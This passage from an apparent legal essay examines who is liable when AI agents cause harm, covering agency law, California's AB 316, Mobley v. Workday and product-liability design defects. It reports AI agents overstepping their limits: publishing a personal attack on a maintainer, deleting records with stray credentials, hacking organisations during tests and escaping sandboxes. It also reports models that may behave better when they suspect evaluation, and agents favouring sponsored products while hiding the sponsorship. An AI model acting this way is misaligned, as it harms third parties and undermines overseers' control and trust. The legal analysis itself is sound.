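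The log-based method is useful, especially because it lets a court classify each step of an incident separately. In February 2026 a coding agent published a personal attack on a software maintainer who had rejected its code. Its operator had told it to find bugs, respond to activity on the coding site GitHub and write a blog, and reportedly did not review the post. Yao classifies the operator's assignment of the work as collaboration, the agent's writing of the attack as a shift towards drift, and its publication of the attack as a failure to ask for confirmation. The attack reads as if the agent had a grudge, as the auditor at Morrisons did. Under Yao's approach, a court can ignore the resentful tone and look at what the operator had delegated.

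The legal consequences Yao attaches to the categories are less convincing. When a user sets only the goal, Yao compares the AI agent to an independent contractor, so the user would usually not be liable for the means it chose, and liability would tend to fall on the developer or deployer. But whether a worker is a contractor depends on the hirer's *right* to control the work, whether or not the hirer uses that right. The distributor can change its AI agent's instructions at any moment, restrict its tools and stop it halfway through a task. Treating the agent as a contractor because nobody was giving it detailed instructions would also reward the distributor for supervising it less.

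Yao applies the frolic doctrine to drift. The user's liability "detaches entirely", and the developer becomes strictly liable for designing a system that could abandon the user's plan without checking. The victim of a human employee's frolic can still sue the employee, but software can't be sued, so the victim needs another defendant. Yao's answer is the developer, whose liability depends on proof of a design defect. If the developer had built in regular checks and the software drifted anyway, the supplier might recover nothing, even though the distributor had left a powerful credential where the software could use it.

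To help claimants with evidence, Yao suggests that when the company controlling the log has kept a poor one, a court could treat the gaps as evidence of defective design or shift the burden of proof to that company. Otherwise, the company with the most to lose from a good log would have a reason not to keep one.

### "The AI did it on its own"

Companies may make a simpler version of the frolic argument, claiming that they are not responsible because the AI agent acted on its own. California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars that defence.

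AB 316 mainly prevents companies from treating software as an intervening actor. In negligence law, another person's independent act can break the chain of causation between a defendant's carelessness and the injury. If a distributor carelessly left a credential where an AI agent could find it, AB 316 stops the distributor from arguing that the agent's actions broke that chain.

AB 316's effect on arguments about scope of employment is less clear. If the distributor argues that the software was on an independent course of conduct, the supplier could object that this is the forbidden defence in different words. The distributor could answer that the supplier has to prove scope, so disputing it is not a defence. A court could separate two claims. AB 316 should bar the claim that nobody chose the act, but the distributor should remain free to show that the act had no connection with the work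 it had assigned to the software.

AB 316 does not create liability either. The supplier still needs a claim in negligence, product liability or some extension of respondeat superior, and the distributor can argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that someone else was partly at fault. Yao similarly points out that the statute rejects autonomy as a complete excuse but does not divide responsibility between user and developer.

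FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson took a similar position at a Reuters event on September 25, 2026. Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* reports his argument that when a tool does what someone tells it to do, nobody asks what to do about the tool. Ferguson objected to language that makes AI agents sound like people, and thought audit trails would show what had happened. He also suggested that developers should be liable for harm when they instruct agents in cybersecurity tests that lead to hacks, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *FTC probes AI labs over potential risks to consumers*. Days later, an FTC official confirmed an investigation covering Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI labs.

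Ferguson's remarks indicate how the FTC may use its powers against unfair or deceptive practices, but they do not bind courts. They also fit some incidents better than others. Anthropic told its models to break into something, whereas PocketOS told its agent not to take this kind of action, and OpenAI's models acted against the goals of their tasks. In the latter two cases, comparing the software to a tool that obeys its user leaves out the difficult question of who pays when the tool does something else.

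Ferguson would also limit developers' liability. In 2024, as a commissioner, he dissented from the FTC's action against Rytr, whose writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. As Brinsa summarises his view, a provider is liable only if it knows, or has reason to know, that the recipient will use its product to break the law, not merely because somebody could use it to deceive.

The defence that the software acted alone may still work where a statute requires intent. Zweifel-Keegan describes Senate testimony by Paul Ohm, a Georgetown law professor, that hacking laws are poorly suited to AI agents because the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act covers people who access computers intentionally. If no person at the developer or deployer intended the access, a claim under that Act may fail even though a negligence claim would succeed. Some senators want to close this gap. Law360's *Senate Panel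 Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports a bipartisan push for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models.

### Whether any harmful act is still unforeseeable

Under AB 316 and *Bushey*, a company's liability can depend on what it could have foreseen. Foreseeability also matters in the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's account of English law, which makes an exception for unforeseeable kinds of acts. According to Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*, the Taskforce says much also depends on the system's capabilities and autonomy, and on how much supervision people gave it or should have given it.

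The Taskforce's test for the exception concerns whether acts "of the kind in question" were foreseeable. Everybody knows that a chatbot will get some sentences wrong, so its errors can be foreseeable as a kind even though nobody can predict which sentences will be wrong. A defendant might argue for a very wide exception on the ground that an AI system's acts are always unforeseeable, because the Taskforce treats unpredictable output as one of the defining features of AI, as Mishcon de Reya explain. But the test does not require the specific act to be foreseeable.

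The result therefore depends on how broadly a court describes the act. The same deletion is unforeseeable if described as "the AI agent deleted this supplier's records at 2:14 a.m. to clear a stock error", but foreseeable, at least after PocketOS, if described as "the AI agent used access it should not have had and destroyed data". Yao accepts that a broad description of a failure can establish that a company owed a duty of care, but argues that it does not help divide fault among several companies.

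Each published incident also makes the next one easier to foresee. Before February 2026, the operator of a coding agent could have plausibly argued that nobody expects such software to defame a stranger, but that argument is now much harder to make. *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (Chan, 2026) quotes Kok Tin Gan, a cybersecurity executive, who thinks people who give an AI a goal and leave it to choose the means "should not be surprised" by acts outside the intended scope. In *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility*, Monroy expects that jurors may treat unexpected conduct as foreseeable and as evidence of inadequate safeguards.

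Lost data, unauthorised spending, false statements and break-ins are familiar kinds of harm, and all are now foreseeable when a general-purpose AI agent has access to email, payments and other companies' systems. A defendant could more plausibly call a harm unforeseeable if it was a remote consequence or resulted from a new capability. For example, if the supplier's missing stock records delay a part for an ambulance in another state and a patient dies, a court could find that the distributor should have expected lost data but not a death. Similarly, a small distributor may have no reason to know that last week's update enabled its purchasing agent to do something no earlier version could, although the developer that tested the update may know.

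In England, the Taskforce treats misuse by outsiders separately. According to Pinsent Masons, it thinks a company is unlikely to be liable for a bad actor's misuse of its AI unless the AI was obviously dangerous or the company failed to prevent misuse that it could and should have prevented. The more general-purpose the AI, the more extreme the circumstances would have to be for the company to be liable. This favours developers of general-purpose models when a criminal gives the instructions, but it should not protect them when the model departs from lawful instructions, because general capability then makes a wider range of harmful acts foreseeable.

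Even if almost every kind of harm by an AI agent is foreseeable, the *Bushey* test still limits liability, because Friendly also required a connection between the harm and the special risks of the business. That is why the government would not have paid for a fire at the bar. The distributor would not be liable for the warehouse manager's search of his ex-wife's email if he could have done the same with any AI agent on his own phone. It would be liable for the stock records, because the job it gave the software brought the software into the supplier's system.

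## Whether the developer is a seller, an agent or a second principal

The AI agent entered the supplier's system on the distributor's business, but other companies also shaped what it did there. Suppose a model developer trained the language model, and an application builder turned it into an AI purchasing agent and sold it to the distributor. The developer's training made the model keep trying when a command failed. The application builder let the AI agent search the distributor's files and didn't require it to ask before deleting anything. The distributor left the supplier's credential in one of those files, and an employee told the AI agent to get the brake pads by Friday whatever it took. If the developer, the builder, the distributor or the employee had acted differently, the stock records might not have been deleted.

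Cheong and colleagues argue that AI agents don't fit the two-party structure of agency law. Control over an AI agent is spread across the model's weights, the system prompt, the tools and the safety filters, most of which the user can't see or change. They acknowledge that human agency often involves several organisations too, but there the law can treat each link in the chain as one principal and one agent. A company that trains a model shapes how the model reasons, which goes beyond giving it instructions from outside.

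The law could treat the application builder or the model developer as a legal agent that works for the distributor through software, as a second principal for which the software also acts, or as a seller whose role mostly ended with the sale.

### Mobley v. Workday

The best-known US case on an AI developer as a legal agent concerns hiring. Derek Mobley is Black, over 40, and has anxiety and depression. According to his complaint, from 2017 onwards he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's software to collect and screen applications, and was rejected each time. He applied to the insurer Unum at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected at 1:50 a.m. Hewlett Packard rejected him for a job whose requirements matched the work he was already doing there as a contractor.

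In February 2023 Mobley sued Workday but none of the employers. The main federal laws against employment discrimination, including Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, apply to employers and define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. Workday argued that it was only a software vendor. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the first complaint in January 2024. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* explains that the complaint did not support the claim that Workday was an agent. Mobley then amended the complaint to add more facts.

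On July 12, 2024, the US District Court for the Northern District of California let the central claims proceed (*Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss*). Judge Lin held that a company can be liable as an employer's agent if the employer delegates a traditional employer function to it, such as rejecting applicants. Mobley had plausibly alleged that Workday's customers did this. He alleged that the software recommended some candidates and rejected others, rather than just applying the employer's criteria mechanically. The rejections in the middle of the night suggested that no person had made the decision.

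Lin contrasted this with a spreadsheet. If an employer uses one to sort applicants by date of birth and filter out everyone over 40, the company that made the program is not the employer's agent, because the program takes no part in deciding whom to hire.

At the hearing, Lin had asked Workday about a vendor that knowingly sells employers a tool that rejects everyone who attended a historically Black college, without telling them it does this. Workday's lawyer accepted that an employer would have to know about this to be liable for intentional discrimination. Lin concluded that, without agency liability, it appeared nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination in that case.

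The alleged legal agent in *Mobley* is the company Workday, not its software. Workday can sign contracts, owe duties and pay damages, so the objections to treating software as a legal agent do not arise. When Lin wrote that nothing in the statutes distinguishes between delegating functions to "an automated agent versus a live human one", she meant that Workday cannot avoid being an agent by using software to do the delegated job. She compared Workday to the administrator in *Spirt* (1982), which calculated retirement benefits from mortality tables that gave men higher payments. Under Workday's argument, the administrator could have escaped liability by selling the employer a program that did the same calculations.

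Lin rejected Mobley's separate theory that Workday was an employment agency, since it did not find candidates for employers. She also dismissed the intentional discrimination claims because Mobley had alleged no facts showing that Workday intended to discriminate. The surviving federal claims were for disparate impact, in which a practice disproportionately excludes a protected group, whether or not anyone intended it to.

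### The collective and the 2026 rulings

On May 16, 2025, the US District Court for the Northern District of California (2025) granted preliminary certification of a nationwide collective on the age claim. This allowed Mobley to notify other applicants aged 40 or over, who could then choose to join. The court found that the applicants had enough in common because he alleged that the same policy of using Workday's AI to assess applications had affected them all. Workday could still argue later, with more evidence, that the applicants' situations were too different. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) calls the standard for this step a "low bar".

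The collective could be very large. The law firm Proskauer quotes Workday as telling the court that "1.1 billion applications were rejected" using its software in the relevant period. *Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026) describes that figure as applications processed. Either way, it counts applications rather than people, and it does not show how many an AI feature had scored. Just over 15,000 people had joined by November 2026.

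Workday has kept trying to narrow the case. In March 2026 it asked for permission to appeal immediately on whether the age discrimination statute lets job applicants, as opposed to employees, sue for disparate impact. On June 22 Lin rejected most of its objections to an amended complaint. Fellows (2026) explains in *The Workday AI litigation moves forward* that California's discrimination law may protect applicants who live in other states if the conduct came from Workday's California operations. Lin also let the plaintiffs argue that the software disadvantaged disabled people through proxies such as gaps in employment.

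On November 10 Workday asked Lin not to certify several proposed classes and to break up the age collective. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises its filings. Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". Two different companies built the three features in dispute, and each customer chooses whether to enable them and how to configure them. Workday also argues that the plaintiffs report the same results, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had enabled one of these features and from nearly 500 that had not. Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027. No court has yet found that Workday discriminated against anyone, or that it was in fact any employer's agent.

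Workday argues that recruiters decide whom to reject, so a court could judge only job by job whether Workday acted as an agent. If agency depends on what each employer delegated, this is at least partly right. A recruiter who reads every application and glances at the score has delegated very little, while one who never opens a low-scoring application has delegated the decision to reject it. Workday could then be a supplier to the first recruiter's employer and an agent of the second's, although both employers bought the same software.

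### Control over a system the customer cannot inspect

Under the Restatement, an agent must be subject to the principal's control. Lin based her order on delegated functions and said little about control. She even gave the customers' lack of tight control over Workday's tools as a reason for holding Workday liable. The Ninth Circuit had refused in *Miller v. Maxwell's* (1993) to make individual supervisors personally liable, partly because employers already had ample reason to control their conduct. Lin thought this reasoning did not apply to an outside company whose software the employer did not closely control.

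That helps Mobley under a functional test, but it could hurt him under the common law. Chang nevertheless wants to base Mobley's claim on the common law, because in *Nationwide v. Darden* (1992) the Supreme Court held that an undefined common-law term in a federal statute normally keeps its common-law meaning. This would protect the claim from changes in government policy, such as the decision in January 2025 by the federal agency that enforces Title VII to withdraw its guidance on AI in hiring.

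Chang therefore has to show that the employer controls the vendor, and argues that this requires only the *right* to control it, even if the employer can't inspect the system. The Restatement's comments to § 1.01 support this. Under them, a person can be an agent even if the principal has no right to control their professional judgment, and a principal who never uses the right of control still has it. A client who doesn't understand her tax lawyer's reasoning can still tell him to settle. Similarly, Chang argues, an employer that can't see how Workday ranks applicants can still reconfigure or disable features, audit the results, override a rejection or end the contract.

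Workday could reply that a company is an independent contractor if its customers can neither direct nor monitor its decision rules. Chang answers that a contract's label does not determine whether someone is an agent. That is correct under § 1.02, but Workday's objection is also about the facts. A better answer is that some independent contractors, such as the tax lawyer, are their clients' agents, while others, such as a bakery that supplies a restaurant with bread, are not. Chang cites a federal appeals court that distinguished the "minimal level of control" needed for agency from the much greater control that makes an agent an employee. Workday could therefore be its customers' agent without being their employee.

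Most of the powers on Chang's list don't distinguish a client who hires a lawyer from a restaurant that buys bread from a bakery. The restaurant can also inspect the bread, throw it away, change its order and end the contract. Unlike the client, though, it cannot instruct the bakery how to deal with other people on its behalf. An employer that tells Workday's software to stop rejecting applicants without degrees seems closer to the client than to the restaurant. Yet if the employer changes the setting itself, nobody at Workday receives an instruction, and the employer may just be operating a product. Chang shows convincingly that a principal can control an opaque system, but is less convincing that a software customer is a principal.

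Chang distinguishes agents from toolmakers by how much their software influences the hiring decision. Under this test, a vendor is an agent if its software rejects people before any human sees their files, but not if it only supplies a database of candidates without scores. If the software only makes recommendations, the vendor's status depends on whether recruiters really consider them or almost always follow them. Chang argues that a company that publishes a model's weights for anyone to download has no agency relationship with its users, because they have not delegated anything to it.

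California adopted a similar test in October 2025. Its employment regulations define an "agent" as a person who acts on an employer's behalf to exercise a function that employers traditionally exercise, including through an automated decision system. Chang thinks this confirms the common-law argument. But the definition does not mention control, so it looks more like a replacement for the common-law test, and plaintiffs outside California cannot assume that their courts will accept it.

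### If the purchasing agent's builder were a legal agent

The same idea could apply to purchasing. Stanford Law School suggests that a company that provides an AI shopping service could be the customer's legal agent, with the customer as the principal. In the running example, the application builder would be the distributor's legal agent, and the software would be the builder's tool.

Treating the application builder as the distributor's agent would fill a gap in the seller's remedies. Suppose the distributor escapes the $80,000 order because it was so unusual that a careful seller would have telephoned first. The builder, unlike the software, can warrant its authority to the seller, so the seller could sue the builder for breach of that warranty unless the seller actually knew that the order was unauthorised. If the order did bind the distributor, the distributor could sue the builder for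 exceeding its instructions. If the distributor could resell the parts for only $65,000, it might claim the $15,000 difference.

The supplier would gain much less from calling the application builder an agent. *Mobley* depends on statutes that define an employer's agent as an employer, which makes the agent directly liable for discrimination. The common law of torts has no equivalent rule. A legal agent is liable for its own torts, like anyone else, so the supplier would still have to prove that the builder was negligent or sold a defective product. Calling the builder an agent also would not make the distributor vicariously liable for the builder's wrongs, unless the distributor controlled the builder's work closely enough to count as its employer. A claimant therefore cannot apply the reasoning in *Mobley* to the deleted stock records.

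The duty of loyalty also makes it difficult to treat the application builder as a legal agent. A legal agent that acts for both sides of a deal needs the informed consent of both. If the application builder also sold its product to the parts seller, it would be acting for the buyer and the seller at once. Software companies routinely sell to both sides of a deal, and few customers would expect them to turn down the second sale. Customers could consent in the terms of service, but the need for that consent suggests that most software companies never undertook an agent's duties.

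### Shadow principals

The developer may influence an AI agent to serve the developer's own purposes as well as the customer's. Lee (2025), in *AI Agents’ Shadow Principals*, argues that developers exert "persistent, extensive, obscured, though incomplete influence" over AI agents that supposedly act for their users. Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, had already used the term "shadow principals" for platform providers and advertisers as well as developers.

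All four of Lee's adjectives fit the purchasing agent. The model developer's training affects every order long after the sale, and it affects the choice of seller as much as the wording of an email. The distributor cannot see this influence. But the influence is incomplete, because the developer doesn't know about the brake pads and didn't decide to buy them.

The existing categories for a second principal do not fit the model developer well. Coprincipals appoint one agent together for the same transaction, as two sisters might to sell a house they inherited, but the model developer did not join the distributor in buying parts. An undisclosed principal is someone for whom an agent makes a deal without telling the other side, and the seller can usually hold that principal to the contract. But nobody bought these parts for the model developer.

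The gap matters when, for example, the developer earns a hidden commission. Suppose certain sellers pay the model developer to favour them, and the AI agent buys 1,000 parts at $80 although another seller offers identical parts at $74. The distributor loses $6,000. This is plausible, since Cheong and colleagues cite a study of 23 language models, most of which recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents and concealed the sponsorship.

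If a human purchasing manager had taken the commission, the distributor could have made her hand it over. The software has no commission to hand over and owes no loyalty. The developer took the money, and if it were the distributor's legal agent, it would have to hand the money over just as the manager would. If it were only a seller, the distributor would need to show that it had made a false statement or broken a promise in the contract. Calling the developer a second principal describes its influence accurately but does not make the commission unlawful, because two principals do not automatically owe each other loyalty.

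Lee's "shadow principal" therefore needs new duties. Lee wants to reconfigure agency law's existing tools rather than abandon them. The rule on agents who serve two sides could be a starting point. A court or legislature could require a developer to disclose any interest that conflicts with the user's, and forbid it to steer the AI agent towards that interest without the user's informed consent. This would help the distributor with the commission, but not the supplier, whose complaint is not about loyalty.

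The employee with two employers is a more useful model for the supplier. In *Viasystems v. Thermal Transfer* (2005), a fitter's mate crawling through a factory duct broke part of the sprinkler system and caused a flood. One company employed him and another was also supervising his work. The English Court of Appeal held both vicariously liable, because both had been entitled and obliged to stop him, and divided the cost equally between them. If a court applied this to the stock records, the supplier could collect the whole $400,000 from either the distributor or the application builder, and leave them to divide it. This would help the supplier if the distributor had only $20,000.

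The court would still need to find a tort without a human wrongdoer. The comparison also fits some developers better than others. An application builder that runs the purchasing agent on its own servers and can halt it mid-task resembles the second company at the factory. A model developer that sells access to its model and does not watch individual purchases resembles it much less.

Shared liability would also ease a problem of proof. Cheong and colleagues note that the same harmful act could result from careless testing, from a risk the developer knew about and ignored, or from a deliberate trade-off to prevent something worse, and an outsider usually can't tell which. They propose a statute that divides duties among the companies in advance, as US law does for investment advisers, brokers and custodians. After harm occurs, they would shift the burden of proof to defendants that hold the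 evidence, or impose strict liability for defined categories of harm. These proposals are more precise than treating the developer as a second principal, but they draw more on regulation than on agency law.

### What a server can refuse

Desai and Riedl are more optimistic about the number of companies involved. Most online software has a client, which sends requests, and a server, which decides whether to carry them out. An AI agent is usually the client, so it cannot place an order over $50,000 if the payment server rejects orders that large. The law, by contrast, can usually respond only after a human agent has disobeyed. Desai and Riedl therefore consider these server constraints arguably stronger than the law's hold over human agents. They would also use explanations both before and after an AI agent acts, so that users can prevent mistakes as well as correct them.

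This is a good answer to the claim that nobody can control an AI agent, but it does little to settle who should pay. The server that mattered for the deletion was the supplier's, and it accepted the credential. The same thing happened to PocketOS, whose infrastructure provider's system accepted a digital key with blanket authority. So even the victim may have been able to prevent the loss. If the supplier gave every customer a credential that could delete all its records, the distributor could fairly argue that the supplier should bear part of the $400,000.

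Client-server software also makes the companies' roles easier to distinguish, because the court can look at which company ran each server and what that server was set to accept. If the application builder ran the payment server and the distributor had entered a $50,000 limit, the builder could hardly blame the model for the $80,000 payment.

### The developer as a seller

If the application builder and the model developer are only sellers, agency law mostly does not apply to them. The parts seller and the customer with the $600 refund would have claims against the distributor alone. The supplier could also sue a developer for a defective product, without showing that the developer acted for anyone. The distributor's own claims would depend mostly on its contract with the application builder, which the builder probably wrote.

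Suppose the distributor pays $1,000 a month for the purchasing agent. The contract limits the builder's liability to 12 months' fees, or $12,000, and makes the distributor responsible for everything the AI agent does on its account. The distributor also agrees to reimburse the builder for claims by outsiders, a promise called an indemnity.

If the supplier sues the distributor and wins $400,000, the distributor can recover at most $12,000 from the builder and bears the other $388,000. If the supplier instead sues the builder and wins $400,000, the builder pays and then demands the money back from the distributor under the indemnity. Under the contract as written, the distributor bears nearly all of the loss in both cases.

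The result is different if the distributor has only $20,000. The contract does not limit the supplier's claim against the builder, because the supplier never agreed to it. The builder must pay the full $400,000 and can recover at most $20,000 from the distributor. A right to sue the developer therefore protects victims when the deployer is insolvent, even under a contract this one-sided. Courts may also refuse to enforce some of these terms, particularly if the builder was grossly negligent.

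Chang relies on indemnities to answer the fear that agency liability would paralyse the software industry. Staffing agencies have operated under such liability for decades, and Workday can negotiate with its customers over who ultimately pays. This argument is plausible when the customer is a large employer with its own lawyers. A small distributor that accepts standard terms online does not negotiate, and will probably bear whatever risk the builder does not want.

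Fellows advises employers to look for indemnities, promises about bias testing and rights to audit the software in their vendor contracts. But on Chang's theory, audit rights are evidence that the customer has a right to control the vendor, so a customer that bargains for them makes it easier for a court to treat the vendor as its agent. The vendor might then refuse to grant them, which raises the wider problem of whether basing liability on control discourages it.

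The indemnity and the limit on liability would protect the builder more than a clause denying that the builder is the distributor's agent, because they can apply whatever role a court gives the builder.

### When nobody can identify the developer or the deployer

These arguments all assume that the supplier can find the companies involved. Shruti Rajagopalan's article on governing agentic AI, excerpted in Marginal Revolution, sorts deployments into three categories according to who stands behind the AI agent:

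- One firm both builds and deploys it.
- The developer and the deployer are separate firms, and both are known.
- Nobody can identify a developer or a deployer.

The break-ins during Anthropic's and OpenAI's tests belong in the first category. The developer there is also the deployer, so it makes no practical difference whether the developer is a seller, an agent or a second principal. The victim still has to establish a ground for liability.

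*Mobley* and the running example belong in the second category, where the developer's role matters most. That role determines whether a seller can sue on a warranty of authority, a distributor can recover a secret commission, and a supplier can collect from a second company.

In the third category, the supplier has the more basic problem of finding someone to sue. Suppose an unknown person downloads a model with published weights, builds an AI agent around it, rents a server under a false name and disappears. The AI agent keeps running and deletes the supplier's records. Rajagopalan tests agency law, product liability, enterprise liability, negligence and strict liability against this category, and finds that all five fail because there is nobody to hold responsible. The company that published the weights may be known, but according to Chang it is not an agent, and it may have had no contact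 with whoever deployed the model.

Some proposals would hold the AI agent itself responsible. Marginal Revolution's *Capitalizing untethered AI agents* (2026) describes a suggestion by Argentina's president, Javier Milei, to let AI agents own and manage corporations and bear responsibility for them. Such a corporation, like the A-corps that Arbel and co-authors propose, could pay victims only if somebody had put enough money into it.

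Rajagopalan would instead require a person or company to be responsible for every AI agent. The proposal draws on the rules for aircraft, ships, drones, driverless cars and motor carriers, and has six layers: registration, identification, verification, financial responsibility, traceability throughout the AI agent's life, and suspension. In the running example, the supplier could look up who was responsible for the AI agent that deleted its records, claim against that person's insurance or other funds, and ask the authorities to suspend the AI agent.

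Somebody who rents a server under a false name will not register voluntarily. Aircraft registration works partly because an aircraft needs an airport, where officials can check it. An AI agent needs computing power and usually accounts and a way to pay, so cloud providers, banks and large online platforms would have to make the equivalent checks. If these businesses refused to serve unregistered AI agents, an anonymous deployer would find it much harder to keep one running. An AI agent running on a privately owned computer with stolen credentials could still get past these checks.

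## Product liability and negligence as the alternative

If the supplier can identify the companies behind the AI agent that deleted its stock records, it may not need agency law. It can treat the purchasing agent as a tool and sue whoever built it badly or used it carelessly. The court would then examine what people at the distributor, the application builder and the model developer did, without having to decide whether software can be an employee, commit a tort or go on a frolic.

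A judge can adopt this approach without extending any doctrine to software, because it relies on duties that companies already owe. It also lets the supplier sue the builder directly if the distributor cannot pay.

### Defects in manufacture, warnings and design

Section 2 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability (1998) divides defects into three kinds. A product has a manufacturing defect if it "departs from its intended design", and the seller is liable however careful it was. Suppose the builder designs its purchasing agent to block all deletions, but a corrupted installation file leaves the block out of the distributor's copy. The builder would have to pay for the resulting harm even if it had checked its files thoroughly.

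Faults like this are unusual in software because every copy is normally the same. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, would widen the category by treating flawed training data as a manufacturing defect. Suppose the builder trained its AI agent on 50,000 example tasks, and a labelling mistake marked 300 careless deletions as successes. On this view the data resemble a contaminated ingredient, and the builder would be strictly liable. Herbosch acknowledges that no established case law supports the idea. The idea is also awkward because the bad data would affect every copy, as a design defect does. The claimant would also have to show what the builder meant the data to contain, which is easy for mislabelled examples but much harder for text collected from the internet.

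A product has a warning defect if reasonable instructions or warnings would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and the product is not reasonably safe without them. The builder could have told customers that its AI agent tries any credential it finds. The supplier would never have seen that warning, but it could still argue that the builder should have warned the distributor. But a warning does not excuse a bad design. Under the Restatement's comments, a company that can reasonably remove a risk from its product should do so instead of warning customers about it.

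Most claims about AI agents will concern design. Under § 2(b), a design is defective if a "reasonable alternative design" would have reduced or avoided a foreseeable risk, and leaving it out makes the product not reasonably safe. The claimant usually has to identify the alternative. The claimant's burden is lighter in California. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* quotes a California jury instruction under which the claimant only has to show that the design was a substantial factor in causing the harm. The company must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Some states also let claimants argue that a product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect.

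### The feature that would have saved the stock records

Suppose again that the supplier's system rejected an order for brake pads, and the AI agent used a stray credential to delete the stock records and clear the error. The supplier has to name a change to the product that would have prevented the deletion at a reasonable cost.

Narrower permissions look like its best choice. The builder could have limited the AI agent to the credentials a customer had assigned to the task, so the agent could not have used the stray one even after finding it. Many business systems already restrict employees' accounts this way, so the builder would struggle to call the idea impractical. The main drawback is the time customers would spend assigning credentials.

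A confirmation step would have worked only if somebody had read the request. Herbosch discusses "alert fatigue", in which people who see too many warnings stop heeding them. An employee who receives 300 requests a day will soon approve them all. The supplier should therefore propose a narrower step, such as requiring confirmation only for permanent deletions on another company's system. An employee might see such a request once a month.

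A stop button probably would not have prevented the PocketOS deletion, which took nine seconds, too little time for a supervisor to react. Most of the products Staufer and colleagues studied had a documented stop option, which would help to show that a button was feasible, but not that it would have prevented this deletion. An automatic halt is a better candidate than a button if it stops the AI agent whenever it tries to use a credential from outside its task.

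Courts weigh the cost of a precaution against the harm it would prevent. Under the formula Judge Learned Hand set out in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a precaution is worth taking if it costs less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. Suppose each customer's AI agent has a 1 in 2,000 chance per year of causing a deletion that costs $400,000, an expected loss of $200 a year. If narrower permissions would remove almost all of that risk for $30 per customer per year, the builder has little excuse for leaving them out. Requiring an employee to approve every step might be just as safe but cost each customer $5,000 a year in staff time, so the builder could reasonably reject it.

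Herbosch notes that the alternative could even be a product without AI. The builder would answer that an ordinary online order form cannot compare prices or negotiate, so it isn't a real alternative for customers who want those things.

Legislation could make feasibility easier to prove. *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, in The Regulatory Review, summarises Senator Warner's AI AGENT Act, which includes rules on limited authorisation and records. If the Act became law, a builder that followed those rules in one AI agent would struggle to claim that the same features were impossible in another.

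### A safer model as evidence

The supplier might also argue that the model itself could have been safer. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes tests of Anthropic's models in a sandbox, an environment meant to isolate software from other systems. The testers had deliberately weakened the sandbox. Claude Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside it in 39% of scenarios, while the later Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1%.

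If the purchasing agent ran on Mythos 5, these figures would be good evidence that a developer can measure this behaviour and greatly reduce it. They might also help a claimant prove causation, which requires showing only that the newer model would more likely than not have avoided this incident. If the same ratio held outside the tests, the newer model would have avoided about 92% of such incidents.

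But the ratio may not hold outside the tests. The scenarios gave the models unusual opportunities to misbehave, so 39% is not the rate at which Mythos 5 would misuse credentials when buying brake pads. Mythos 5.2 also said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was being tested, which Anthropic says makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in a UK government test, a pre-release version considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Some of the improvement could therefore come from the model behaving better when it suspects a test.

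The figures also don't show what Anthropic changed, what the change cost, or whether anyone could have made it earlier. A builder that sold its product in July 2026 could not have used a model that came out in November. The same tests gave 3.3% for another Anthropic model, Opus 5.5, and that figure would be more useful to the supplier if the builder could have chosen Opus 5.5 at the time.

Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence may cause a further problem, because it bars a claimant from using a safety improvement that the defendant made after the accident to prove that the earlier product was defective. If the deletion happened in August and the supplier sued Anthropic, the supplier could not use Mythos 5.2 to show that a safer model was feasible unless Anthropic disputed that it was.

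### Whether software is a product

Product liability applies to an AI agent only if the agent is a product. Courts have traditionally applied it to tangible things, such as cars and bottles, and have sometimes treated software as a service.

The leading decision on AI is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide after months of talking to AI characters on the Character.AI app. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company and Google. According to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*, the company argued that strict liability did not cover its chatbot because the chatbot was software, not a tangible good.

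Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss the product claims in May 2025. Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* quotes her ruling that the app was a product so far as the claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". That should help the supplier, since deleting stock records does not express an idea. The distinction would be harder to apply to the promise of a $600 refund, which consists of words.

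Conway also let Garcia pursue Google as the maker of a component. Garcia alleged that Google had built the original model and had substantially participated in integrating its technology into the app. The supplier could use the same theory against the developer of the model behind the purchasing agent. The supplier would have to show either that the model was defective, or that the developer substantially participated in integrating it into the agent and that the integration made the agent defective. A developer that only sold the builder access to a general-purpose model on standard terms would have a good defense to the second claim.

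In *Garcia*, Conway decided only whether the case could continue. Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, warned that early victories like this one might give claimants false hope. In January 2026, the parties agreed to settle the case and four related ones, so no appeals court will review the ruling.

Courts have disagreed about whether other kinds of software are products. In 2023 a California state judge held that social media platforms were not products but allowed negligence claims against them to continue, while a federal judge in the same state accepted product liability claims over particular design features. In 2025 a Missouri appeals court held that Lyft's ride-hailing app was a product. Ramakrishnan regards the question as unsettled. Herbosch expects courts to treat AI agents as products, but finds the argument against doing so most persuasive when the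 manufacturer runs the software itself and sells only its output. A purchasing agent that the builder hosts and rents out by the month closely resembles that case.

### Lost data and lost sales

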